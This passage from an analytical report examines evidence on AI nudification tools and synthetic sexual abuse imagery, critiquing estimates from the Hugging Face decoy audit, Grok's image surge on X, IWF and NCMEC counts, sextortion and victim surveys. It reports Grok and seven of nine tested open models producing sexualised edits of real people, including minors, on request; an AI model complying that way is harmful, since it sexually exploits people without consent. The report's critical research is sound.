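Figures for money and downloads also become harder to interpret. Mantzarlis (2025), in *AI Nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, estimates that the whole nudification business makes up to $36 million a year. In early 2026, investigators found 38 apps in the Apple and Google stores that, Gangwar reports, had made $122 million and been downloaded 483 million times. These app figures are totals for the apps' whole time on sale, so comparing them with the annual estimate doesn't show how much the business grew. If many of the apps also had ordinary uses, as the face-swapping apps did,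 the totals also include people who didn't use them to make nude images.

### From tools to victims

The number of victims depends on how many people use each tool, how many targets each user chooses, and how often different users choose the same person. A count of tools measures none of these. If a website with 50 customers closes and they all move to a competitor, the count falls by one but the number of victims stays the same.

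Counts of ads are an even less direct measure of the number of victims. Indicator's *Meta is still running thousands of ads for AI nudifiers* reports more than 25,000 such ads on Meta's platforms in 2025. A later batch of 4,431 ads led to only 13 websites and six apps, an average of about 230 ads per service. Some of these services apparently never delivered the promised images, which suggests that some were scams. Such a service has paying customers but produces no fakes, although a stranger may still end up with the victim's photograph.

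The totals also depend heavily on the search method. Indicator's *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year*, published in September 2026, covers part of the year in which AI Forensics identified more than 84,000. Both counts include only the ads that researchers found in Meta's advertising library. More than half of the ads in Indicator's sample promoted websites or publishers it had already reported to Meta, so much of the apparent growth in advertising may come from the same few sellers.

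One popular service can also matter more than hundreds of obscure ones, but a count gives them all equal weight. xAI's addition of image editing to Grok, for example, counts as only one new tool.

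## What users request and what the tools produce

In 2026, researchers learned more about what people ask these tools to do and what the tools produce. AI Forensics put its own image editors on Hugging Face and recorded users' requests. Several groups collected thousands of Grok's images on X after xAI made it easier to alter other people's photographs.

### Image editors on Hugging Face

Besides storing models, Hugging Face hosts about 1.5 million demos called Spaces, web pages where visitors can run a model for free without installing anything. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026) found some Spaces built to undress the person in a photograph. It also found posts comparing undressing services by price and by "identity retention", meaning how well the edit preserves the face. Hugging Face's policy forbids sexual content made without explicit consent.

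On 25 June 2026, Bouchaud and Semenzin collected the most-liked Spaces in 14 categories, up to 100 in each. They then used a language model to look for safeguards in the source code of those that produce images or video. Only 3% checked the finished picture, usually with a filter written for Stable Diffusion, and none checked the prompt or the uploaded photograph.

Developers can also build a safeguard into the model itself by training it to refuse some requests. To check for this safeguard, Bouchaud and Semenzin tested the nine models behind the most prominent image-editing Spaces. They gave each model an AI-generated picture of a woman, to avoid harming a real one, and asked in one plain sentence for a partly nude version. Seven complied. According to *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026), Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse such requests.

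The researchers tested only nine models, but these were the ones a visitor would see first, and an abuser needs only one that works. The count of seven that complied is probably a minimum, because the researchers did not try to get around refusals and used synthetic images of only one kind of subject. In the test of face-swapping apps by Daffalla and colleagues, eight filters failed only for people with dark skin, so a model that refused here might have complied with a different photograph.

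The audit does not report a measure of likeness. Bouchaud and Faddoul (2026), in *Automated Detection of NCII Capability*, suggest comparing the faces before and after the edit. This omission probably matters little for undressing, since such local edits preserve most of the face.

### What people asked the decoy to do

For a week, Bouchaud and Semenzin also ran non-working image-editing Spaces, where visitors uploaded a picture, typed an instruction and got a generic error message. The researchers logged the submissions but not accounts, addresses or device details. They did not advertise the Spaces as sexual, and they used a notice to tell visitors not to submit personal information or pictures they had no rights to.

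After removing duplicates, the researchers had 1,081 requests in 33 languages. They used Google's Gemma 4, a model that reads images and text, to sort the requests, and checked some of its answers by hand. The published percentages are calculated from different totals, so the table gives approximate counts instead.

| Kind of request | Published share | Approximate number | Share of all requests |
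|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 73% of all requests | 789 | 73% |
| Undressing or sexualising the person pictured | 83% of sexual requests | 655 | 61% |
| The same, where that person is a woman | 95% of the 655 | 622 | 58% |
| Sexual and concerning a minor | 6.7% of sexual requests | 53 | 4.9% |
| Recognisable public figure | 3.6% of all requests | 39 | 3.6% |

The remaining 27% were ordinary jobs such as removing a background or restoring an old picture.

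The figure for minors is a share of a subset of requests, though it is easy to misread as a share of all requests. The US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) described the subset correctly when it quoted the figure in a letter to Hugging Face two days after publication. Bouchaud and Faddoul later wrote that children appeared in "up to 4.5%" of all queries, slightly below the 4.9% that the original percentages imply. They don't explain the difference of about four requests.

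### Who used the decoy

The 73% figure comes from people who tried an unfamiliar editor on Hugging Face, a site for open models. The site probably attracts a larger share of sexual requests than image editors in general do, because the big chatbots will remove a background for free but refuse to undress a classmate. People who want the latter have to look elsewhere, while those with ordinary edits have many other free options.

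Bouchaud and Semenzin call their 73% a lower bound because they did not market the decoys as sexual. That is reasonable in comparison with Spaces that advertise nudity, but the share could just as well be lower for a well-known general editor on the same site.

The error message may also have inflated the share of sexual requests. Visitors who suspected a filter had a reason to reword their request and try again, while someone with an old family photograph would probably have left after one or two tries. The researchers removed duplicates, but that would not necessarily have caught reworded requests. Without account records, we can't tell how many people made the 655 requests.

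Requests to Grok on X for sexualised images of real people were concentrated among repeat users. Fontana and colleagues could count users because these requests are public posts. In their sample from February and March 2026, 839 people had obtained such an image. About a fifth of them (170) had done so more than once, and they accounted for 56% of the cases. The nine most active users accounted for 20%.

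### Errors by the sorting model

Errors in automatic sorting affect small categories much more than large ones. Fontana and colleagues used a different model to look for sexualised images in 50,041 conversations. It flagged 2,643, and a person reviewed them all and kept 1,526. The other 1,117 were false alarms, 42% of everything flagged but only about 2.3% of the conversations that contained no abuse.

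If Gemma 4 made false alarms at the same 2.3% rate, it would have wrongly labeled about seven of the roughly 292 ordinary requests to the decoy as sexual, which barely changes the 73%. It would also have wrongly labeled about 17 of the roughly 736 sexual requests about adults as concerning minors, which is a third of the 53 reported. The real rate is unknown, and the model may also have mistaken some older teenagers for adults. The figure for minors would still be alarming at two-thirds of its published size, but it is much less certain than the figure for sexual requests overall.

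Bouchaud and Semenzin also say it is unclear how many of the people in the uploaded pictures were real. Some pictures may have been AI-generated, and a few adults may have uploaded pictures of themselves. The 655 requests therefore can't all be counted as attempts to make NCII, although most of them likely were.

### How Grok's editing feature spread

Grok could already produce sexual images months before the scandal. In August 2025, xAI introduced a "Spicy Mode" for adult content on Grok's own website. The University of Oxford notes that users had been able to upload a picture and have the person in it undressed since xAI launched its image generator, Grok Imagine, and that victims had already complained. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that requests on X to undress people grew throughout December.

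*Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reported that late that month X added an "edit image" button that let users alter pictures already on the platform. The Independent dates the feature to 29 December. Two days later Elon Musk, who owns both companies, shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini.

*Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, about 14 times the 311,762 it had posted in the previous nine days. On 2 January, Reuters journalists watched public requests to Grok for ten minutes and counted 102 attempts to put people in bikinis.

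Many targets had only posted a photograph of themselves. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) describes teenagers, mostly girls, who asked Grok for something harmless, such as a picture of themselves as a ballerina. Other users then replied with sexual or degrading requests about the same photograph, and Grok posted the results in the thread.

X restricted the feature in two steps while regulators in several countries opened investigations. On 9 January (8 January in some accounts), it first limited image generation through Grok's account to paying subscribers. AI Forensics found that verified users made 22% of the images before the change and almost all of them afterwards. Ashley St Clair, one of the women targeted, told Fortune (2026) that many of the accounts harassing her had been verified all along.

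On 14 January, X announced that it had blocked Grok's account from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. DW quotes the company as saying the block also applied to paying subscribers. It did not cover Grok's separate app and website, where Conger and colleagues reported that people could still make sexual images in private.

### Two estimates for January

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, estimated that 3 million of the 4.6 million images Grok posted between 29 December and 8 January were sexualised. It based the estimate on a random sample of 20,000 images. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that CCDH found 12,995 sexualised images in the sample, and that 101 of them probably showed children.

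To scale up from a sample, multiply the share found in it by the total:

$$\hat{N} = \frac{k}{n}\,M$$

Here $k$ is the number of matching images in the sample, $n$ is the sample size and $M$ is the total number of images. CCDH's published results imply a total of about 4.62 million images, so each sampled image represents 231 images. For children, the sample had 101 matching images, which gives an estimate of 101 × 231, or about 23,300.

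Another random sample would have contained a slightly different number of such images. The typical size of that variation is

$$\text{SD} = \sqrt{n\,p\,(1-p)}, \qquad p = \frac{k}{n}$$

For the images of children, $p$ is 0.00505 and the standard deviation is about 10. A 95% range of 1.96 standard deviations either side runs from about 81 to 121 images in the sample. Multiplying by 231 gives roughly 19,000 to 28,000 images. For all sexualised images, $p$ is 0.65 and the standard deviation is about 67, so the range extends only about 30,000, or 1%, either side of 3 million.

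Conger and colleagues made a separate estimate for The New York Times, using two AI models to analyse 525,000 images that Grok posted from 1 to 7 January. One model identified images of women, the other judged whether an image was sexual, and the team checked a selection by hand. They concluded that at least 41% of the images were sexualised images of women. At that rate, 4.4 million images would include about 1.8 million sexualised images of women.

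Most of the gap between 1.8 million and 3 million exists because CCDH also counted men and children. Its figure for women, according to The Independent, was almost 2 million, or about 43% of the total. The two groups' estimates for women were therefore within a few percentage points of each other, even though they used different samples and software.

### What counts as sexualised

CCDH's definition of a sexualized image is broad. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* quotes it as covering photorealistic people in sexual positions, angles or situations; people in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing; and images with sexual fluids. Musk's picture of himself in a bikini would count, and so would an invented model in a swimwear advertisement. Researchers who used other definitions found very different shares of sexualized images.

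| Who counted | Period (2025–26) | What they counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of anyone, including people in swimwear | 65% |
| Conger and colleagues | 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | 41% |
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal attire | 53% |
| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February to 27 March | Explicit requests to sexualise a real person that Grok fulfilled | 3% |

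Yet another estimate, by the researcher Genevieve Oh, put the share at 85%, as TechSpot reported in January.

The drop from 65% to 3% does not measure the effect of X's restrictions because the two studies measured different things. Fontana and colleagues began collecting data after both restrictions were in place, but they also counted conversations, while CCDH counted images. They counted a conversation only if it contained an explicit request, and CCDH did not examine requests. Fontana and colleagues say they cannot tell whether abuse rose or fell. AI Forensics made a fairer comparison by using one measure throughout, and found that images of people in minimal attire fell from about half of the total to under 10% by mid-January.

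A narrower definition that counted only nudity would miss many sexualised images, even though the people in them may feel just as exposed. Fontana and colleagues sorted the confirmed cases by type of edit, and most involved more than one type. Users asked for more revealing clothing in 60% of cases and a sexualised outfit in 54%, but asked to remove clothing or increase nudity in only 42%. In one in five cases, they asked for a different pose or camera angle. Bouchaud and Faddoul found similar requests in the decoy's log, where some users wanted a woman kept dressed but put in a sexual pose.

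Some abuse is not sexual. AI Forensics gives the example of removing a Muslim woman's hijab from an image. She may experience this as being undressed in public, but an ordinary nudity filter would not detect it. CIR's *Grok'd* examined 1,625 requests for abusive images of various kinds, collected on 7 January. Women were the subject of 72% of the requests, and almost all of those were sexual. The sample included only abusive requests, so it can't show how common abuse was.

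### How far the classifier could be off

CCDH had a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-mini, judge the 20,000 images. Red Hot Cyber, a cybersecurity news site, gives its accuracy as an F1 score of 95%. This score combines precision $P$, the share of flagged images that really are sexualised, with recall $R$, the share of sexualised images that the model flags:

$$\frac{2}{F_1} = \frac{1}{P} + \frac{1}{R}$$

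The true number of sexualised images is the number flagged multiplied by $P/R$, where $P$ is precision and $R$ is recall. If the two are equal, false alarms and misses cancel out and the estimate stays at 3 million. But a model would also have an F1 of 0.95 if it missed nothing and 9.5% of its flags were wrong, which would put the true number at about 2.7 million. If it raised no false alarms but missed 9.5% of the sexualised images, the true number would be about 3.3 million. The estimate could therefore be off by about 10% in either direction, ten times the sampling error.

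Reviewers at CCDH checked every image the model had flagged as showing a child and kept only those in which the person was clearly a minor. This removed false alarms, but the reviewers would not have seen images the model missed. The count also probably leaves out teenagers who could pass for adults. The estimate of 23,300 may therefore be too low, even by CCDH's own definition. It also excludes about 9,900 cartoon-style images of children, which CCDH estimated separately.

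Bouchaud found fewer such images in an equally large sample that mostly covers the days before the surge. Google's Gemini model classified 2% of the images as showing someone aged 18 or younger, and most of these were not sexual. Bouchaud reviewed these by hand and found 30 that showed girls or young women in minimal attire, compared with CCDH's 101. That difference is too large to be chance, but the dates and definitions differ, and Bouchaud's 30 leave out boys and any fully dressed child in a sexual pose.

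Removal was slow. Holyrood, a Scottish politics magazine, reports that 29 of CCDH's 101 images were still publicly accessible in posts on X on 15 January.

### Consent is the largest unknown

Neither estimate measures how many images were made without consent. CCDH did not look at the prompts, as Engadget points out, so its 3 million images include both altered photographs of real people and pictures of fictional people that Grok generated from text descriptions. An AFP story on SpaceDaily also says the report gave no figure for non-consensual images. But an AI-written summary in the OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) describes all 3 million as non-consensual.

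Excluding images of invented people or people who had asked for the picture would leave about 2 million images if they made up a third of the total, and 1.5 million if they made up half. No published evidence shows which share is closer to the truth, and either correction is far larger than the 1% sampling error.

Bouchaud provides some indirect evidence about who asked for edits of whom. When someone mentioned Grok in a reply, the post above it was by a different user 97.5% of the time. That figure covers every kind of mention, including questions about the news, and only about a quarter of the mentions were clearly requests for images, so it isn't strong evidence that people were editing strangers' photographs.

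Fontana and colleagues read the wording of their 1,526 confirmed cases. In 57, the user claimed to be the person in the picture, and in the other 1,469 the request was about someone else. Wording can mislead, since a harasser can write "me" and a woman can ask on behalf of a friend who agreed. Still, it suggests that people who ask Grok to sexualise a real person are seldom the ones pictured. The number of January's images that showed a real person remains unknown.

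The number of victims is also unclear. The 20,000 images in Bouchaud's sample came from about 8,500 users, and one user can ask for many versions of the same photograph. Conger and colleagues compare Grok with MrDeepFakes, which at its peak in 2023 hosted 43,000 sexual videos of 3,800 people, an average of about 11 each. They have no count of the people depicted in Grok's images, so the comparison shows that Grok's output was much larger but not how many more people it harmed.

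### How the predictions fared

If people make more fakes when fakes become easier to make, the number should jump within days of a popular service adding the feature, and Grok's output did jump. But Grok had needed only one photograph before 29 December too, so a drop in the number of photographs needed cannot explain the surge. The button saved a few steps, and Musk told millions of people about the feature in a post.

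The timing suggests that publicity drove the increase more than the button did. The earlier nine days, when Grok posted 311,762 images, include 29 and 30 December, when the button was already available. Even if Grok had posted all of them on those two days, the daily rate would have been about 156,000, less than a third of the average after Musk's post. Users could also see and copy other people's requests, which they can't do on a private website. The Grok case therefore supports the view that distribution matters at least as much as cost.

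By some measures, most targets were private people. Only 3.6% of the requests to the decoy and 6% of the Grok images in Bouchaud's sample involved a recognisable public figure. But in both cases the software counted everyone it failed to recognise as not public, including minor influencers and people who do not exist. Fontana and colleagues estimated a much lower share of private people for Grok, 22.7%, but this is also uncertain because a manual check found that their model had assigned the right public role only 52% of the time. These estimates differ so much that a small change over time would be impossible to detect, and neither service has an earlier measurement for comparison.

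The decoy's visitors may also have been self-selected. Ready-made fakes and likeness models exist for actresses but seldom for neighbours, so people using a one-photograph editor could mostly target private individuals even if the overall mix of victims had never changed.

The Hugging Face audit shows only that a substitute is available for the likeness models that were removed. It does not show whether people who lost a likeness model switched to an editor. The decoy could not show this either, because its operators knew nothing about their visitors' past.

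Minors were the subject of 6.7% of the decoy's sexual requests but only 0.8% of Grok's sexualised images. Many users might hesitate to request sexual images of minors in public, under their own account. Grok may also have refused some requests that the decoy would have logged. CCDH's broad definition of "sexualised" lowers Grok's percentage by adding many images of adults in swimwear to the total.

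Neither source shows that classmates are responsible. The decoy recorded nothing about its users, and the replies Bouchaud describes could have come from anyone who saw a teenager's post. Usually only someone who knows the victim can work out who made an image, so evidence about classmates has to come from young people, their schools and the police.

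## Reports from victims, hotlines and police

When a fake circulates in a school, pupils, teachers and police can often work out who made it. *Harm without limits* (2026), by the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and gets it removed, describes several such cases. In Spain in 2023, 20 girls aged 11 to 17 came forward as victims of nudification apps. Press coverage linked 11 boys to making the images or sharing them on Telegram and WhatsApp. In Romania, a high-school boy made fake nudes of 11 classmates.

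South Korea had the same problem on a national scale in 2024. Thousands of sexual deepfakes circulated through Telegram networks that targeted people in the military and at more than 200 schools and universities. Teenagers and people in their twenties made up 92% of the victims, and more than 80% of those arrested were teenagers. The arrest figure may overstate teenagers' role, since a boy whose classmates recognise his work is easier to catch than a stranger using a false name.

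These cases confirm that classmates use tools that need only one photograph against each other, as the argument from cost predicts. Nobody counted such cases in the same schools earlier, so we can't tell from them whether this has become more common.

Surveys of pupils have a similar gap. IWF cites a 2026 survey by the UK Safer Internet Centre in which 12% of 13-to-17-year-olds had seen people their age use AI to make sexual pictures or videos of others. The 12% are witnesses, so the figure doesn't measure how many pupils made such images or appeared in them. If 24 pupils in a year group of 200 see one boy make a fake of one victim, 12% of the group will answer yes.

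### IWF's counts of synthetic abuse images

IWF's analysts are legally allowed to search for abuse material, so they count what they find themselves as well as what the public reports. In 2025, they assessed 8,029 AI-made images and videos as showing realistic child sexual abuse, 14% more than in 2024, according to IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). The separate counts for stills and videos moved in opposite directions.

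| Realistic AI-made material | 2024 | 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still images | About 7,030 | 4,586 | 6,310 |
| Videos | 13 | 3,443 | – |
| Reports containing such material | 193 | 491 | – |

The number of stills for 2024 is inferred. A 14% rise to 8,029 in 2025 implies a total of about 7,040 in 2024, of which only 13 were videos. The number of stills for 2025 comes from IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. If the two years are comparable, stills fell by about a third in 2025 and videos account for the entire increase. Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, reports that analysts found more stills in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

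Some of the fall and recovery may come from where analysts happened to look. IWF's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) counts the reports that contained such material. If every item came from one of them, the average report held about 36 items in 2024 and 16 in 2025. With so few reports, one large collection on one website can move the annual total by thousands.

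The IWF says its analysts record an image as AI-made only when the source or the metadata (information stored with the file) indicates this. Euronews' *‘Infinite violations’* (2026) also lists obvious mistakes in the picture and the victim's word as grounds. Analysts used to recognise many fakes by their glossy, airbrushed look, but in 2025 they increasingly saw synthetic images that were grainy and badly lit, like amateur photographs. They can identify some fakes only because they know the child and know that the pictured event never happened.

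A realistic fake of an unfamiliar child, with its metadata removed, will probably be counted as a photograph. The IWF recorded 449,298 abuse images in 2025 and classed about 1% of them as AI-made. If 1% of the other 444,712 were fakes that analysts mistook for photographs, they missed about 4,400, and the true number of fakes is almost twice the published one. The number missed probably also grows as generators improve, so a fall in the published count could mean either that there are fewer fakes or that analysts are missing more of them.

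Mistaking a real abuse photograph for a synthetic one is worse than the reverse, because police may not look for the child. Even a correct decision takes time that investigators could spend helping other children. AI can also make the people in a real photograph harder to identify, and IWF analysts have seen offenders discuss using it to alter faces and other recognisable features in real abuse images for this purpose.

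### Real children in the images

The IWF's totals don't separate images of real children from images of invented ones. They also don't measure the number of children, since the same child can appear in many images. The evidence that real children's photographs are used comes from what analysts see on forums and from children who ask for help.

In December 2025, analysts found 202 downloadable models on one dark-web forum. Some generated likenesses of identified abuse victims, child actors, influencers and child athletes, and others generated particular acts or body features. IWF had earlier found one user sharing models of 128 different victims, and believes this person is still active. One survivor, whom IWF calls Olivia and who is now in her twenties, was abused between the ages of three and eight. Offenders can download free models trained on images of that abuse.

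According to IWF, a likeness model of a particular child takes as few as 20 to 30 pictures and 15 minutes of training, about the same as one of an adult. The number of pictures needed helps explain why the models depict child actors and children whose abuse was filmed repeatedly, since dozens of pictures of them exist. There may be only a few of an ordinary child whom an offender knows slightly.

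The IWF reports that some newer models produce highly convincing abuse images from a single reference picture without additional training. It does not give the share of images made this way, which would be hard to measure because one can seldom tell from a finished image how many photographs were used to make it.

In at least two cases, young people reported sexual deepfake clips of themselves to Report Remove, a confidential service for under-18s in the UK run by the IWF and the helpline Childline. Each clip began with what looked like an ordinary clothed selfie and continued with a very similar-looking person in a sexual scene. The young people left no comments, so analysts inferred from the clips how they were made. Two cases can't show how common this is, but they are about as direct as evidence of harm from one everyday photo can be.

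Unlike the boys in the school cases, users of the dark-web forums tend to avoid commercial services such as Grok because a company could identify them. They prefer models they can run on their own computers, and some forums ban anyone who tries a commercial service. A filter on a popular service would therefore do more to stop students than forum users.

### NCMEC's 1.5 million reports

Far larger numbers come from the United States, where companies must report suspected child sexual exploitation to the CyberTipline, run by the nonprofit National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* puts the number of reports with some connection to generative AI at 4,700 in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025.

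A report is one notification from a company or a member of the public, so the number of reports does not equal the number of images, offenders or victims. One report may contain many files or none, and different companies can report the same picture. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, only 48% of the 29.4 million images that companies submitted that year were unique.

Most of the jump came from Amazon, which filed about 1.1 million of the 1.5 million reports after scanning the data it was collecting to train AI models. The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026) reports that the company removed the material before training but did not say where it came from.

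The scans compared files with a database of hashes, which are digital fingerprints of known abuse images. In *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn explains that the reporting form had a single box marked "Generative AI". A company could tick it because a user had generated an image, a user had typed a request, or an old photograph had turned up in training data. In the first half of 2025, companies ticked the box on 485,000 reports, about 380,000 of which came from Amazon. None of Amazon's reports concerned AI-generated material. Amazon had also set its scanner to accept loose matches, so many of the files may not have been abuse images.

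For six months, journalists and politicians took these reports as evidence of a flood of synthetic images. HSToday's *Surge in Online Crimes Against Children Driven by AI*, for example, covered a half-year rise from 6,835 to 440,419 reports under that headline. NCMEC has since published a breakdown for the whole year:

| What the 2025 reports concerned | Minimum number |
|---|---|
| Amazon's scans of training data | 1,100,000 |
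| Users altering or engaging with an abuse file through AI, with no text prompt in the report | 145,000 |
| An AI connection of unknown kind | 133,000 |
| Users uploading a file with a text prompt to try to generate abuse images | 30,000 |
| Other abuse material that companies found in training data | 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-made abuse images | 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as sexual chat | 3,000 |

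NCMEC adds three of these rows together to count more than 182,000 reports of offenders possessing, generating or trying to generate synthetic abuse images. About four-fifths of those reports are in the row of 145,000, where the starting point was already an abuse file. The row of 30,000 reports, which involved an uploaded file and a prompt, most resembles single-image personalization. NCMEC does not say how many of those files were ordinary photographs of children, or how many attempts succeeded.

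Excluding Amazon, reports still grew between fivefold and elevenfold from 2024 to 2025. Subtracting Amazon's 1.1 million reports leaves about 400,000 for 2025, while adding up the other rows gives 330,000. The remainder for 2024 is between 36,000 and 67,000, depending on how many of the 30,759 reports that Amazon's AI division filed that year had the box ticked. Radar Digital's *Child exploitation and AI* (2026) gives a rise of more than 8,400% over two years. That matches an increase from 4,700 to about 400,000, so it apparently excludes Amazon, but it still includes the 133,000 reports in which NCMEC could not tell what AI had to do with the case.

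Company practices also affect the remaining reports. When a company starts scanning its users' uploads, it files more reports even if abuse hasn't increased. Reports also vary in quality. X.AI was among a dozen companies whose 2025 reports mostly lacked enough information to identify the jurisdiction of the offence, though NCMEC saw significant improvement in early 2026.

The box led people to overestimate AI-made material, but companies also left much of it unmarked. Between January 2023 and December 2025, NCMEC's staff classified more than 158,000 submitted images and videos as AI-generated, while companies had marked only about 11,000 files that way.

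The number of identified children is much smaller. NCMEC knows of more than 275 direct victims of AI-generated abuse images, although one of its publications starts the count in 2023 and another in 2024. In many cases the offender was someone in the child's life with direct access to them. This fits the school cases, but such victims are also the easiest to identify because they or their families can name a suspect.

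### Asking children directly

A survey can reach children who never contacted a hotline. UNICEF, the child-protection network ECPAT and the police organisation INTERPOL ran one across 11 countries. IWF quotes its finding that at least 1.2 million children disclosed that someone had manipulated their images into sexually explicit deepfakes in the past year. In some of the countries, this was one child in 25.

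The 1.2 million figure must be a projection, since no survey interviews that many victims. Researchers multiply the share of sampled children who say yes by the number of children in the country, so a small error in the share becomes a large error in the total. Suppose 40 of 1,000 surveyed children, or one in 25, say yes. The formula used earlier for samples of Grok's images gives a standard deviation of about 6, so the 95% range is about 28 to 52 children, or 2.8% to 5.2%. In a country with 5 million children, that is 140,000 to 260,000 victims.

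When an experience is rare, a few misunderstandings can also inflate the count considerably. If 1% of the children who had never been targeted misread the question and answered yes, they would account for about 10 of the 40 positive answers. The survey could also undercount victims, because children can't report fakes they have never seen, and some who have seen one will not tell an interviewer. Even if the true number were half the projection, it would be thousands of times the 275 victims NCMEC knows of.

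Many more people fear such images than have experienced them. In the UK Safer Internet Centre's survey, 60% of young people worried that someone might use AI to make inappropriate pictures of them. Among children aged 8 to 12, 63% were concerned about peers making sexual images of other young people.

Neither hotline's figures cover adults, because both organisations deal with images of children, so their totals leave out a large part of the problem.

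### Sextortion

Sextortion is blackmail with sexual images, usually for money or more images. It normally depends on persuading the victim to send a nude picture. An extortionist with a nudification tool can skip that step, so refusing to send anything no longer protects a child. NCMEC has seen cases in which a child refused and the offender made a fake nude of the child and threatened them with it. IWF has heard from girls terrified that an extortionist would send such fakes to their parents or friends.

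The best-documented example is a manual of more than 210 pages on extorting sexual images from children, which IWF obtained in February 2024 after a tip from the public. It recommended using nudification tools to increase the pressure on a victim. The author claimed to have blackmailed 13-year-old girls, which may be a boast, but the manual shows that by early 2024 at least one person was teaching others to combine nudification with extortion.

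It is unclear how often this happens, because the main statistics mix real and fake images. NCMEC received about 50,000 reports of financial sextortion in 2025, an average of 137 a day, which was 37% higher than the daily average in 2024. It knows of at least three dozen teenage boys in the United States who killed themselves after becoming victims. Many of these cases follow the older pattern, in which someone using a fake account persuades a boy to send a real picture. In the UK, 95% of the sextortion reports to Report Remove involve boys, according to IWF's *'Sextortion' Reports Hit Record High Among UK Under 18s*.

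Childlight's *Into the Light Index* estimates that 9% of children face online sexual extortion before they turn 18. Childlight, a research institute at the universities of Edinburgh and New South Wales, drew on 147 studies from 60 countries, as Salivio (2026) reports in *Childlight warns of rising online sexual abuse of children*. The estimate covers all sextortion, with or without AI, so it measures how many children extortionists already reach and could target with fakes if that became the usual method.

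### What it does to victims

Most of the evidence on effects comes from victims' own accounts. The IWF quotes a girl who was 14 when classmates used nudification apps on her. The body in the pictures was not hers, but she felt "the same shame and the same guilt" as she would have about a real photograph. A survivor of childhood abuse, whom The Guardian called Megan, was afraid that someone would use AI to make it look as though she had enjoyed the abuse. Accounts like these cannot show how many victims react this way or for how long.

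The IWF cites a 2017 survey of survivors by the Canadian Centre for Child Protection. Nearly 70% constantly feared being recognised by someone who had seen their abuse images, and 30% said they had already been recognised. Two-thirds named the endless circulation of the images as a central source of trauma.

Those survivors had suffered physical abuse as well as the circulation of the images, and they answered before modern image generators existed. Their answers are good evidence about what it is like to know that such pictures are circulating. They are weaker evidence about a girl whose classmates faked a nude from her profile picture, because she has no memories of physical abuse. But she also fears being recognized, perhaps more acutely, since the people who have seen the image sit next to her in class. A better study would compare victims of fake images with victims of real ones and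 with similar pupils who were neither, and follow all of them for several years.

Some people change their behaviour before anything has happened to them. The Children's Commissioner for England found that some girls posted less online to protect themselves, and compared this to girls not walking home alone at night. For an adult who needs a public profile to find clients or a job, posting less could mean losing income. *Reducing the Risk of Image Nudification*, a guide for people facing abuse through technology, lists strained professional relationships, anxiety, depression and isolation among the consequences. It also notes that some abusers use fake nudes to threaten or control current and former partners. Neither IWF nor the guide estimates how much work or income victims lose.

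IWF also argues that synthetic images endanger children who are not in them, because viewing the images reinforces sexual interest in children. It rejects the suggestion that they could be a harmless substitute for real abuse material. It cites a 2021 survey by the Finnish group Protect Children, in which 44% of 5,171 respondents said that viewing abuse material had made them think about seeking contact with a child, and 37% said they had sought it. The respondents were self-selected users of abuse material of any kind. People who already wanted contact may also be more likely to look for such material, so the survey can't show that viewing it led them to seek contact. The survey is still a strong reason to doubt that the images keep offenders away from children.

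### Databases built from news stories

Incident databases collect cases from many countries and are easy to search, so it is tempting to use them to measure trends. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that groups news articles about the same event into one entry. AI then summarises the event and classifies it as an incident, meaning that harm occurred, or only a hazard.

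A case enters the database only if the press reports it. Most victims have good reason to avoid publicity, and services such as Report Remove promise them confidentiality. Cases that become news tend to involve a famous person, a large company or an unusually large number of victims. Entries can also represent very different amounts of harm. The millions of images made with Grok and a case at a single school could each be one entry, and an event that several newspapers describe differently might be entered twice.

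The automatic classification also introduces errors. OECD's *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* classifies the audit by Bouchaud and Semenzin as an incident "directly causing harm", although the woman in the test picture was AI-generated. The entry also mentions images of minors, but the decoy that received requests about minors never produced an image.

A rise in entries can therefore reflect more harm, more press interest or more research. The database is useful for finding cases to investigate, but the number of entries is not a reliable measure of the number of victims.

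### Who is targeted, and whether there are more of them

The sources agree most clearly that the victims are mostly female. Girls appeared in 97% of the AI-made images that IWF assessed in 2025 and in 98% in the first half of 2026. The victims in Spain were also girls, and those in South Korea were mainly girls and young women. Among adults, women are the subjects of most likeness models on Civitai and most undressing requests to the Hugging Face decoy. Sextortion is the exception, because extortionists who want money mostly target boys. If they switch from real images to fakes, boys could become a larger share of the victims of fake images.

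Victims' ages differ between sources. Children aged 7 to 10 are the largest group in IWF's stills, at 44%, while victims in school cases are mostly teenagers. IWF suggests that younger children may be easier for generators to depict than children in early puberty. The people making the images also differ. Users of abuse forums choose children who match their sexual interests, while pupils choose other pupils.

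It is much harder to establish whether the number of victims is rising. The most relevant series comes from Report Remove and counts reports in which children say that an image of them is fake. IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026) gives 397 such reports in 2025 and 420 in the first six months of 2026, slightly more than twice the 2025 monthly rate. Analysts confirmed that 268 of the 420 contained illegal images, but "faked" is the child's own description and includes ordinary photo editing.

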